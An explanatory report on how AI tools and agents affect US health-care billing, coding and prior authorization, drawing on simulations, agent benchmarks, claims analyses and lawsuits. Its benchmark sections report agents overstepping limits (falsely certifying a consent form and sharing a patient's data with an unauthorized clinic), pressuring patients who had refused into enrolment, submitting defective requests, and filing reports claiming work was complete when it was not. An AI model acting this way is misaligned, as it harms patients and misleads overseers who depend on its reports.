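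Extra capacity could also lengthen waits. When the hospital gave its flexible capacity to teams with high performance scores, expanding that capacity raised the average wait from 1.88 to 2.23 periods. The capacity went to teams that were already pursuing bonuses rather than to those with the longest queues. Without that allocation rule, the expansion left the average wait unchanged at 1.88 periods.

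Wang and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite the hospital's rules repeatedly, keeping the versions that did best in simulation. When the objective was profit alone, upcoding rose from 75.8 to 80.7 percent. When the objective combined funds with reputation and penalized several kinds of harm, the best program had no upcoding and refused 3.3 percent of patients, compared with 6.8 percent under the profit-oriented rules. It also kept about 75 percent of the funds.

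This apparent way around pressure migration depended on changing more than the administrator's rules. The search could also edit parts of the teams' behaviour, including the formula for choosing a billing code. The program reached zero upcoding by adding a huge penalty to that formula for any large gap between true and coded complexity. A hospital could put such a rule into its own coding software, but the payer, which is usually the party that wants upcoding to stop, can't do so when it audits from outside.

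Medi-Sim's teams follow fixed formulas and are limited to five responses. Wang and colleagues checked that the simulator reproduces the direction of nine known findings, such as hospitals upcoding when payment depends on diagnosis. This is a fairly weak test, since the five responses come from the same economic literature as the findings. They didn't fit the simulator to any real hospital, so the 63.6 percent figure is not an estimate of actual upcoding. The simulator models conflict between a hospital's administrator and its own teams, and doesn't include an insurer with its own software.

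A simulation can stay closer to real data. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026), a study of Medicare Advantage's risk formula, starts with health conditions that people reported in a national survey, where there was no billing incentive. It then raises the frequency of selected diagnoses among 5,000 simulated beneficiaries to match published estimates of how much more often plans record them. A version of Medi-Sim built this way could give some indication of the size of pressure migration as well as its direction.

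### Good letters and bad requests

The software that providers use to request approval has a simpler task than Medi-Sim's teams, and researchers can test it directly. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three language models write letters for 45 synthetic cases in rheumatology, psychiatry, oncology, cardiology and orthopedics. Each letter could earn up to 12 points for qualities such as accurate diagnoses, a persuasive argument that the treatment was necessary and a full history of earlier treatments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 11.98, Gemini 2.5 Pro 11.82 and GPT-4o 11.69.

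These near-perfect letters often lacked information an insurer needs to process them. None of GPT-4o's letters included a billing code for the treatment, and only about half of the other two models' letters did. Twelve of Claude's 45 letters stated how long the approval should last, and none of the other models' letters did. A developer who optimized for the 12-point score would have almost nothing left to improve, but insurers might still return the letters for missing information.

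Awan and Raza deliberately withheld the insurer's criteria, so the models also had to guess them. Sixteen cases involved step therapy, a requirement to try certain treatments before the insurer will cover the requested one. Claude fully addressed the requirement in 15 of them, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in only 8. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts, but they checked only five of the 135 letters in detail for these, and every prompt supplied all the relevant facts. The study didn't test whether insurers would approve the requests, and all three models are now old.

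A provider's agent also has to recognize requests it shouldn't send. In the preprint *Hard to Halt*, Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this with 836 synthetic patient records and a simulated insurer website. The agents requested approval for exome or genome sequencing, which reads large parts of a patient's DNA to diagnose rare diseases. Some records contained errors that the agents could not repair. According to *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, the agent receives only a patient's name, finds the record, and must either complete the insurer's form or stop and report the problem.

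Gemini 3 Pro completed 95.45 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 93.67 percent, but both almost always submitted the defective requests too. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash completed only 56.05 percent and held back 17.33 percent of the defective requests, which may be partly because it completed fewer tasks overall. Gemini 3 Pro's failure is harder to attribute to lack of ability, because it identified 91 percent of the problems when Nie and colleagues tested it without the browser task.

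A practice that chose its software by completion rate would therefore pick one of the agents that hardly ever stop. Staff could check each request first, but people are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites evidence of this in medical diagnosis, though the effect varies in size with the task, the interface and who is accountable for mistakes. *AutoOnboarder* has since made the test harder by expanding the five kinds of error to 23, including contradictions between the clinical note and the rest of the record, which a busy reviewer could also easily miss.

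### A provider's agent and a payer's agent on the same case

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both sides of prior authorization. The team, led by the company Actava AI, built a simulator of 20 health-care applications and wrote 75 tasks. In a third of the tasks, agents request approval on behalf of providers. In another third, they review requests for payers, and in the rest they contact patients and write care plans. The agents could consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance policies and medical criteria.

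The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software used Claude Opus 4.6 and completed 28.0 percent of tasks on an average attempt. No combination succeeded on all three attempts at more than 20 percent of tasks. The best result on providers' requests was 29.3 percent, with GPT-5.5, and the best on payers' reviews was 41.3 percent, with Claude Opus 4.6. A language model did part of the grading, and when Chen and colleagues used a different one, the top overall score fell from 28.0 to 21.8 percent. Newer models may well do better.

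Chen and colleagues also had two GPT-5.5 agents, one acting for the provider and one for the payer, work through 23 requests from start to finish. The provider's agent had completed 30.4 percent of these cases alone, but none passed when both agents worked on them. The provider's agent failed to submit two requests, and 18 cases never reached a finished decision by the payer's medical director. Five cases called for a peer-to-peer review, in which the treating doctor argues the case with a doctor for the insurer. The agents didn't request a review in any of these, though they held two in cases that didn't require them.

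Much of the drop to zero could come from the stricter test, in which a case passed only if both sides did everything correctly. GPT-5.5 completed 32 percent of the separate payer tasks, so if success on one side were independent of success on the other, roughly 10 percent of joint cases would pass, or about two out of 23. Chance alone would then produce no passes about one time in ten.

The result also provides little evidence about incentive conflict. Each agent had to meet the requirements of its own role, but the payer's agent was not rewarded for saving money, nor the provider's agent for bringing in revenue. Two agents with opposed targets might fail less often and still do more harm, for instance by disputing six sessions of physical therapy more skillfully. To test that, researchers would have to reward the payer's agent for savings and the provider's agent for approvals, then measure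 whether the patient received appropriate care.

One kind of failure in the patient-contact tasks does look like the result of a bad target. In 337 of the 5,886 attempts that Chen and colleagues counted as failures across the benchmark, an agent kept reframing and expanding the offer of a care programme until a patient who had refused agreed. A programme that measured its software by enrolment would have counted these attempts as successes.

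### Getting the right result by an invalid route

A patient's own agent can harm her while pursuing her goal, even though it has no insurer's budget to protect. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turns 47 real cases from a care-advocacy platform into simulated ones. All three authors are affiliated with Baba, the organization the benchmark is named after. In each case, an agent must work out which insurers, clinics and suppliers to contact and obtain the care or equipment for the patient. It must also get permission before sharing her records, use only facts it has confirmed, and avoid prohibited actions.

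Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They reached every required outcome in 921 runs (46.7 percent) but broke at least one rule in 254 of those. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate by outcome alone, 81.6 percent, but it both reached every required outcome and followed every rule in only 52.5 percent of its runs.

| Model | Reached the outcomes | Also followed every rule |
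|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% |

Most of the missing permissions were the patient's own consent. In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid, the state's programme for people with low incomes. He let the agent contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. Claude Opus 5 certified on the form, without asking him, that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it. It later gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic he had never authorized, citing the consent meant for the primary care office. In sixteen runs of this case, the agent obtained everything required, and in all sixteen the form included a false authorization.

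Runs that reached the outcomes while breaking a rule were longer, at 80 steps compared with 56, which suggests that the agents weren't breaking rules to save effort. The agents opened the guidance on consent in 76 percent of all runs. Among models for which a comparison was possible, 29 percent of runs in which the agent read the guidance had a permission failure, compared with 39 percent of runs in which it didn't. The difference may not be due to the guidance, because the agents chose whether to read it.

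Planning seems to be a large part of the problem. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave models a verified safe route through each case, the rate of fully valid runs rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. Such a route is rarely available for real patients. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so human advocates might break some of these rules too.

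A developer who rewarded agents only for getting the scooter would favour the models that complete the most cases, including models that misuse consent. The developer couldn't rely on the agents' own reports to find every failure, because 233 of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome.

### A constructed case: a hip fracture

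The following case is invented, including every number in it. An 82-year-old woman who lives alone has a Medicare Advantage plan and breaks her hip. The plan pays the hospital a fixed amount for her stay and would pay a nursing home $450 a day. Three systems affect what happens to her:

- The hospital's model aims for discharge by the expected day and no readmission within 30 days.
- The insurer's model forecasts how many nursing-home days she will need, and the plan aims to pay for no more than that.
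- Each nursing home's screen accepts patients whose expected daily cost is below the daily payment.

| Day | What the systems and their owners do | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital's model forecasts discharge on day 5. | She arrives by ambulance. |
| 2 | The forecast stays the same. | Surgeons repair her hip. |
| 3 | The hospital contacts the plan and three nursing homes. | She can stand with two helpers. At night she is confused and tries to get up alone. |
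| 4 | The insurer's model forecasts 14 days, and the plan approves them. Two homes with good night staffing expect her to cost $520 a day and refuse her. The third has no question about nights on its form, expects $400 and accepts. | Her daughter asks for one of the first two homes, but neither will take her. |
| 5 | The hospital discharges her on schedule. | She moves to the third home, where one aide covers the whole floor at night. |
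| 6–18 | The home spends less on her than the plan pays. | She sleeps badly and misses much of her physical therapy. |
| 19 | The plan stops paying after 14 days, as forecast. The home fills her bed. | She still can't reach the toilet alone. Her daughter doesn't appeal, because losing would mean paying for the extra days herself. She goes home with three nurse visits a week. |
| 35 | The hospital records no readmission within 30 days. | She spends most of the day in bed and has no help at night. |

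Every system has met its target by day 35, and she has had neither the night supervision nor the rehabilitation she needed.

Better prediction would resolve only part of this conflict. If the insurer's model learned from past stays, including those that ended because the plan stopped paying, its forecast would be too short for patients like her. A model trained on independent judgments of need might forecast 30 days. The plan would then have a better forecast but also a reason to ignore it, because 16 more days would cost $7,200.

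Better prediction by the nursing homes would have made things worse for her. The third home accepted her because its form did not record her confusion at night. With a better form, it would have refused her too, and she would have stayed in a hospital that was losing money on each extra day. A higher payment for residents who need supervision at night would give the homes a reason to accept her, but also a reason to record confusion at night more often than it occurs. This would be another case of pressure migration, here from selection to coding.

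Medicare does pay plans like hers a fixed amount, and traditional Medicare does pay hospitals a set rate per stay, a method the case assumes her plan copies. Insurers have also used software to forecast nursing-home stays, and the best-known example is nH Predict. Like her daughter, most people do not appeal when Medicare Advantage plans deny prior authorization.

The hospital's discharge model and the nursing homes' screening tools are invented. Medi-Sim's teams refuse complex patients when they put profit first, which makes such tools plausible but is not evidence that nursing homes use them. The full sequence from hospital to insurer to nursing home is also invented, and neither the simulation nor the benchmarks followed a patient through all three.

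## What billing data show about AI documentation and coding tools

In published comparisons, doctors and hospitals bill for more care, or for more complex patients, after they adopt AI documentation and coding tools. Estimates of the increase vary widely, and nobody has established how much of it reflects accurate coding. Claims contain the codes that providers chose, so claims data alone can't show whether a newly recorded illness is one that staff used to overlook or one that the patient never had. Many of the estimates come from organizations with money at stake.

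### More visits, and more billed per visit

In one of the better-controlled studies, A Jay Holmgren and colleagues compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted an ambient scribe with 867 who did not, using nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. They measured output in relative value units, which Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a dollar rate to set the fee.

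Adopters produced 1.81 more units (5.8 percent) and handled 0.80 more visits (2.8 percent) a week than non-adopters. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra units are worth about $3,044 a year per physician. A gift from Ken and Kathy Hao paid for part of the study through a UCSF programme that monitors clinical AI.

Roughly half of the increase in units comes from extra visits, which help patients who would otherwise wait longer. If the average visit had stayed the same, 2.8 percent more visits would have produced 2.8 percent more units. The rest of the increase comes from more units per visit. Doctors may have done more in each visit, recorded more of what they were already doing, or billed a higher level for the same work. Holmgren considers it an open question whether doctors provided more services or changed their coding.

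Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups, which UCSF takes as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. Equal denial rates are weak evidence that the codes were accurate, because insurers can miss an inflated code, and they can change a visit to a cheaper code without denying the claim.

The physicians also volunteered to use the scribe early. If those who already planned to see more patients were keener to try it, some of the increase would have happened anyway. The results come from a single health system, while a five-centre study in JAMA of 8,581 clinicians, including 1,809 adopters, depends less on one employer's habits. But a larger sample can't show whether clinicians provided more care or coded the same care more fully unless someone also compares the notes with what happened in the visits.

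### Why one revenue estimate is four times another

*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a much larger gain of $1,004 a month per provider, which the Peterson Health Technology Institute cites from one health system. That is $12,048 a year, about four times the UCSF figure. The number is linked to a scribe vendor and is close to what vendors advertise. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) mentions one vendor that claims $13,000 a year per clinician.

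Part of the gap seems to come from what each figure includes. The $3,044 equals 1.81 units times 52 weeks times about $32.34, Medicare's rate per unit. Calculating back from the percentages gives a usual week of about 31 units over 29 visits per physician, or roughly 1.1 units per visit. That would be worth about $35, but Medicare pays $95.19 for a level 3 visit in 2026. The units therefore appear to cover only the doctor's own work, about half of Medicare's physician fees, and to exclude the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance. Counting the whole fee would bring the gain to perhaps $6,000 a year, and private insurers' usually higher rates would raise it further.

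The rest of the difference may depend on whose results are reported. UCSF's estimate is an average over all its adopters, compared with colleagues who worked without a scribe, whereas a vendor has reason to publicize its most successful customer. If that customer only compared revenue before and after adopting the scribe, its figure also includes any growth that would have happened anyway. Products differ too, since some scribes only draft the note and others suggest billing codes.

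None of these estimates subtracts the price of the software. A gain of $3,044 might do little more than cover a health system's subscription, while $12,048 would make the scribe a source of income. Either sum is additional spending for payers.

### Visit levels at six health systems

If scribes raise the billing level of visits, the distribution of visit levels should shift at systems that use them. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks for this shift in 2018–2024 claims from all types of payer. Trilliant Health, a health-data company, published the analysis itself and names no outside funder. It chose six large systems that had publicly announced ambient scribes. The table gives the share of visits that each system billed at level 4 or 5.

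| System | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The shares rose everywhere, but the analysis did not compare these systems with any that lacked scribes, and the wider trend was similar. In an earlier analysis, Trilliant Health found that level 4 visits by established patients grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits to physician offices between 2018 and 2023, whether or not the office used AI. The comparison also starts in 2018, while use of ambient scribes grew fastest in the last two years or so, so some of the increase must predate the tools.

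The coding rules also changed in the middle of the period. Before 2021, the level of a visit depended heavily on how much medical history the doctor took and how thorough the physical examination was. Since then, it has depended only on difficulty or time. A doctor can now bill level 4 for spending 35 minutes on a simple problem, or bill a higher level than before for making a difficult decision after a short examination.

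Trilliant Health's breakdown by diagnosis starts in 2021 and so avoids the first jump, though doctors may have taken years to adapt. Between 2021 and 2024, the high-level share for established patients rose in every group of diagnoses. It rose most, from 46.6 to 62.9 percent, in the group "factors influencing health status", which includes check-ups and screening. For ear diseases, it rose only from 33.1 to 35.0 percent. Worsening illness does not easily explain why the share rose most in the group that includes check-ups, although a patient who comes for a check-up may have other problems that the doctor deals with.

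A developer that tuned its software to increase revenue could push visits towards higher billing levels without anyone agreeing to cheat, and each doctor might approve a suggested code that looked plausible. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems, but that argument doesn't rule out this possibility. More usefully, the company observes that the tools leave a digital record of each visit, including its length. An auditor with access to that record could check a level 4 bill against the conversation.

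### What the Blue Cross insurers estimated

The largest estimates come from insurers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of 34 companies that together cover one in three Americans. Its analyses come from Blue Health Intelligence, a company owned by the association and some of its members (BenefitsPRO, 2026). The member companies would pay hospitals less if hospitals accepted the findings.

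Wennberg and colleagues describe the March 2026 analysis. They took inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only those diagnosis groups in which a hospital can record different degrees of severity. A case counted as complex if the hospital billed it with a complication or accompanying illness. They then asked how much less the plans would have paid if the mix of complex and simple cases had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. For a single family of diagnosis groups, this comes down to:

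extra spending = N × (s₁ − s₀) × (P₁ − P₀)

N is the number of admissions, s₀ and s₁ are the complex shares before and after, and P₀ and P₁ are the prices of a simple and a complex case. In an invented example, the complex share of 1,000 admissions rises from 50 to 55 percent, and a complex case costs $5,000 more than a simple one. Hospitals then bill 50 more complex cases, and the plan pays $250,000 more. The calculation holds prices constant but doesn't adjust for patients' health, so if patients became sicker, the resulting cost would be counted as coding intensity.

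The complex share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals with the steepest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the rest. Among plans with about 62 million members, inpatient costs per member grew by 9 percent from 2023 to 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that growth to coding without matching care.

The national totals appear in a separate Blue Cross Blue Shield Association release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*. It estimates that about $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied" to aggressive coding with AI. The brief by Wennberg and colleagues contains neither total and covers only inpatient claims, so it provides no method for the outpatient estimate, which makes up more than two-thirds of the combined $2.3 billion.

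In September 2026, the association published a second analysis of de-identified claims. According to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, the share of inpatient cases that hospitals billed as complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association as concluding that the increase "appears to have added an estimated $942 million" to Blue Cross companies' spending.

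About 70 percent of that $942 million came from secondary diagnoses that moved a case into a better-paid group. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* puts this part at $653 million, from more than 55,000 additional complex cases at about $11,800 each. Multiplying 55,000 by $11,800 gives $649 million, which confirms that the cases belong to the $653 million and not to the full sum.

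The March and September totals measure different things:

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose spending | Projection for the whole country | Blue Cross companies only |
| Period of the claims | April 2022 to March 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Inpatient estimate | $663 million | $942 million |
| Outpatient estimate | At least $1.67 billion | None in the total |

The periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some spending twice. The September inpatient figure for one group of insurers is larger than the March figure for the whole country, so the September estimate can't be the Blue Cross share of the March one. The later period accounts for some of the difference, and the association may have used a narrower test in March for what might be due to AI. The $942 million estimate covers all growth in complex coding. The Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion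 in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) attributes the increase to AI tools, which goes further than the association's own wording.

### How strong the link to AI is

Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how fast their complex coding grew and did not measure whether they had AI. They inferred a role for AI from the timing of the increase, its concentration in a few hospitals and the kind of diagnosis that became more common. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's web account, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, includes one direct comparison. After one facility announced that it was switching to AI, its complexity rating increased by 6.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in its state. This single example, chosen from hospitals nationwide, shows that such a jump can happen but not how large the average effect is.

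The same account cites a 2023 survey in which 46 percent of hospitals and health systems used AI for billing, coding or claims. If nearly half of hospitals had such tools but only a tenth had very steep growth, the tools alone can't be enough to produce it. What the software searches for and how staff use its suggestions may matter more.

Some of the better evidence that these tools raise billing comes from their vendors. In case studies and press releases that Wennberg and colleagues collected, one company reports that its software found $11.3 million a year in new revenue for a hospital system, another reports a 4 percent rise in coding complexity, and a third reports a 5.1 percent increase in revenue. Vendors have reason to exaggerate these figures to hospitals, but they can hardly deny that their products raise billing, and they defend the new bills as correct.

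TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute, like the insurers, concluded that providers' AI increases coding intensity. TechTarget cites two recent studies in support, one of which is the $2.3 billion estimate, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

### Anaemia without transfusions

To tell whether diagnoses were rising because patients were sicker or because coding had improved, the association checked whether treatment had risen too. Its main example in March was anaemia from blood loss around childbirth. If more mothers were losing a dangerous amount of blood, hospitals should also have been giving more transfusions, which claims record reliably.

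| Maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates relatively flat. In the fast-growing hospitals, the transfusion rate rose by half, but the rate of anaemia diagnoses tripled. There was one transfusion for every five recorded cases of anaemia in 2022 and one for every ten by 2025. The added cases were therefore milder on average, or some weren't anaemia at all.

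The fast-growing hospitals also started well below the others. About half of their 8.3-point increase brought them up to the rate other hospitals already had, as one would expect if they had been missing cases, and the other half took them above it. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that this single diagnosis cost an extra $22 million over the study period, but the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's web account gives the same sum for one year.

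The September analysis repeated the test on major bowel surgery, where surgeons can also expect blood loss. Luke Chalker, an association executive who co-wrote the analysis, says in Common Dreams' report that hospitals recorded many more cases of anaemia without a corresponding increase in transfusions. Digital Trends reports that intensive-care use, repeat operations and length of stay were also similar or lower at the hospitals with the fastest coding growth. This strengthens the test, because patients who really were sicker would probably need more of at least one of these.

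But a lack of transfusions doesn't make a diagnosis false. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a critique by coding specialists, disputes the assumption that a patient with this anaemia should receive a transfusion. Transfusion is one possible treatment, not a requirement for the diagnosis. A patient who has lost a moderate amount of blood may need only iron and repeated blood tests. Under federal coding guidelines, a hospital may report a condition that staff evaluated or monitored, even if they didn't treat it.

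The following two hospitals are invented. Each performs 100 bowel operations a year before and after it buys coding software.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have anaemia | 30 | 10 |
| Anaemia recorded before the software | 10 | 10 |
| Anaemia recorded after the software | 30 | 30 |
| Transfusions, before and after | 6 | 6 |

Suppose Hospital A finds 20 cases that its staff used to miss, and Hospital B bills for 20 that don't exist. Their claims are identical. If each added diagnosis brought in $11,800, a plan would pay each hospital $236,000 more for the same number of transfusions. The plan can use the test to see that it is paying more without getting more of the expected treatment, but it needs the patients' charts to tell whether the added cases are real.

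One Blue Cross plan did read patients' charts, in an audit that Wennberg and colleagues quote. The hospital system it audited had recorded anaemia in 2.9 percent of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases the plan checked met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5 percent of the system's maternity patients had anaemia by the plan's standard.

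This is the most direct evidence of upcoding in the Blue Cross material. But the plan chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country and had its own obstetrician review the charts. The account doesn't include the number of charts or the criteria, and it doesn't establish that software suggested the codes. An independent audit that also included hospitals with ordinary growth could find a very different error rate.

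### Sicker patients, missed conditions and new rules

Hospitals offer three other explanations for the rise in coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August before the second Blue Cross analysis, argues that hospital patients are older and have more chronic disease. It cites a rise of about 5 percent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, and describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's cases, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients' health stays the same.

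The association's other point about patients is stronger. Simple cases increasingly go to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the complex ones. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, 370 of them complex. If 75 of the 630 simple cases move to a clinic, the complex share rises to 370 out of 925, or 40 percent. That matches the whole increase in the September analysis, with no additional complex patients. The formula in the March brief would still count about 28 extra complex cases at this hospital.

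This could account for part of the national trend, but it doesn't explain the concentrated increases well. Births rarely move to outpatient clinics, and an ageing population can't explain why anaemia in new mothers tripled at some hospitals within three years and barely changed at others. It doesn't explain the bowel surgery results well either, because if simple operations had moved elsewhere, the remaining patients should have needed more treatment per person.

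The low starting rates at the fast-growing hospitals support the missed-conditions explanation, as does MedPAC's finding that doctors in traditional Medicare under-report diagnoses. A provider expert in an article by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2026) attributes the rise to more accurate documentation. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that billing companies say their tools can correct years of under-documentation, and that they blame the health care billing system for rising costs. An independent review of a sample of charts could quickly confirm or refute the missed-conditions explanation, and the vendors have the access needed to commission one.

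The American Hospital Association points to rule changes, namely the revised visit guidelines and transitions between diagnostic coding systems. The visit guidelines matter a great deal for Trilliant Health's results but much less for secondary diagnoses during hospital stays. A rule that applied to every hospital would not by itself produce a sharp rise in only a tenth of them.

The hospitals' association also accuses insurers of describing their members as sick when Medicare sets the plans' payments, then disputing the same kind of severity on hospital bills, sometimes by downcoding claims without reading the record. It cites MedPAC's finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025, as well as a federal settlement and a state lawsuit over insurers' coding. This is a good reason to doubt that insurers are neutral judges of coding, but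 it doesn't show that hospitals' codes are right. The association also points out that hospitals have legal and ethical duties to code properly, but that doesn't show their codes are right either, since people with such duties sometimes breach them. Bot Mutiny reports that the American Hospital Association responded to the September analysis by saying it lacked the context needed to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

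### Accurate coding that raises spending

The extra money might be neither fraud nor proper payment, though insurers and hospitals often argue as though it must be one or the other. Three versions of an invented case show why. In each, a patient has bowel surgery, her blood count falls afterwards, and software suggests adding anaemia to the bill.

- She lost a lot of blood and received a transfusion, but nobody listed the anaemia. Adding it is accurate, and the higher payment covers care that the hospital gave.
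- She had mild anaemia. A doctor ordered another blood test the next day and she recovered without treatment. Adding the diagnosis may be accurate, but the higher payment is far more than the cost of the test.
- Fluids from her drip had diluted her blood, so one test result looked low although she had no anaemia. Adding the diagnosis is upcoding.

If the added diagnosis moves her into the better-paid group, the plan pays the same higher amount in all three cases, and her own share of the bill may rise too. Much of the disagreement is over the middle case, because the hospital is right that she had the condition and the insurer is right that it paid more for almost the same care. The Blue Cross analysis that Bot Mutiny quotes describes secondary diagnoses that may come from "single laboratory values". Software is well suited to finding these because it can check every result in every chart.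 It will find patients of all three kinds, and a hospital that scores the software on added revenue has no financial reason to distinguish between them.

Payers set prices for the better-paid group of complex patients when hospitals recorded fewer mild cases in it. When software records many more mild cases, the average patient in the group costs less to treat, but the price stays the same until payers change it. Spending can therefore rise even if every code is correct, and a crackdown on false diagnoses would not recover that money.

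Human coders worked under the same incentives. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study covering 2012 to 2016 in which hospitals billed more cases with major complications, and received higher payments, without a corresponding increase in the severity of disease. Federal inspectors found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Trilliant Health cites a multistate estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, before the current tools came into wide use. That is many times larger than either Blue Cross inpatient figure, though they aren't directly comparable because the estimate covers other payers and uses a different baseline.

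The health economist Christopher Whaley sees AI as speeding up the effects of incentives that already existed. The history supports him on the incentives, while the evidence on speed is less complete. Software can search every chart for a fraction of the cost of a human coder, and coding intensity rose very quickly at some hospitals. But to measure how much faster it rises because of AI, researchers would need to follow a large group of hospitals with known adoption dates alongside similar hospitals without the tools, and no published study has yet done this.

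## What investigations and court records show about insurers' review algorithms

Senate investigators, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers have obtained internal documents about the software insurers use when deciding what to pay for. These documents can show what a company measured or discussed at the time. The lawsuits are weaker evidence because the plaintiffs still have to prove their claims. Much of the press reporting relies on former employees.

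### How a forecast could become a deadline

The best-known of these tools, nH Predict, forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which manages this post-acute care for insurers, including Humana since 2017. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, then had naviHealth manage post-acute care for its own Medicare Advantage members.

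*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one such forecast. A patient entered a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides short-term rehabilitation, on June 3, 2019. A naviHealth document included a projection that the patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on the experience of "similar patients." According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

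The match is striking, but it is one case. The evidence for the general process varies from step to step:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A naviHealth coordinator runs nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital | Internal presentation, January 2022 |
| The software projects a number of days from similar patients | Internal document about one patient, 2019 |
| UnitedHealthcare judges its reviewers partly on how strictly they follow the algorithm | Press reports |
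| Coverage ends at about the projected date | Press reports; one patient's attorney |

UnitedHealthcare spokesman Aaron Albright said in 2023 that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide for providers and families (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The 2022 presentation describes the coordinator as using the tool "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation is wrong if it implies that the algorithm decided who could enter a nursing facility.

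Even if the company is right about this, the forecast could still have worked as a target, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. The third step in the table is important because an employee whose appraisal depends on staying close to the forecast has a reason to end coverage around the predicted date, whatever the software's official role.

Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 35 days of care. The average is 16.6 days, so a forecast of 16.6 is right for the group as a whole. If the plan stopped paying for everyone after 16 days, six patients would lose nothing and the other four would lose 2, 4, 8 and 19 days. The plan would then pay for an average of 13.3 days. If the developer trained a new model on the paid days, it would forecast 13.3 days for the next group, and the limit would tighten again. This retraining step is hypothetical, but the initial cuts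 require only that a manager treat the average as a maximum.

### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. According to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, they allege that the company uses a model it knows has a 90 percent error rate to override doctors, and that it does so because only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

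If only 2 in every 1,000 denials led to an appeal, the results of those appeals could not show that 900 of the 1,000 were wrong. The appeal rate also looks too low for these plans. Rogin, reporting for PBS, gives the same 0.2 percent for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021, but patients in Medicare Advantage challenged just under 10 percent of prior authorization denials in 2022. UnitedHealthcare staff wrote in January 2023 of "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care.

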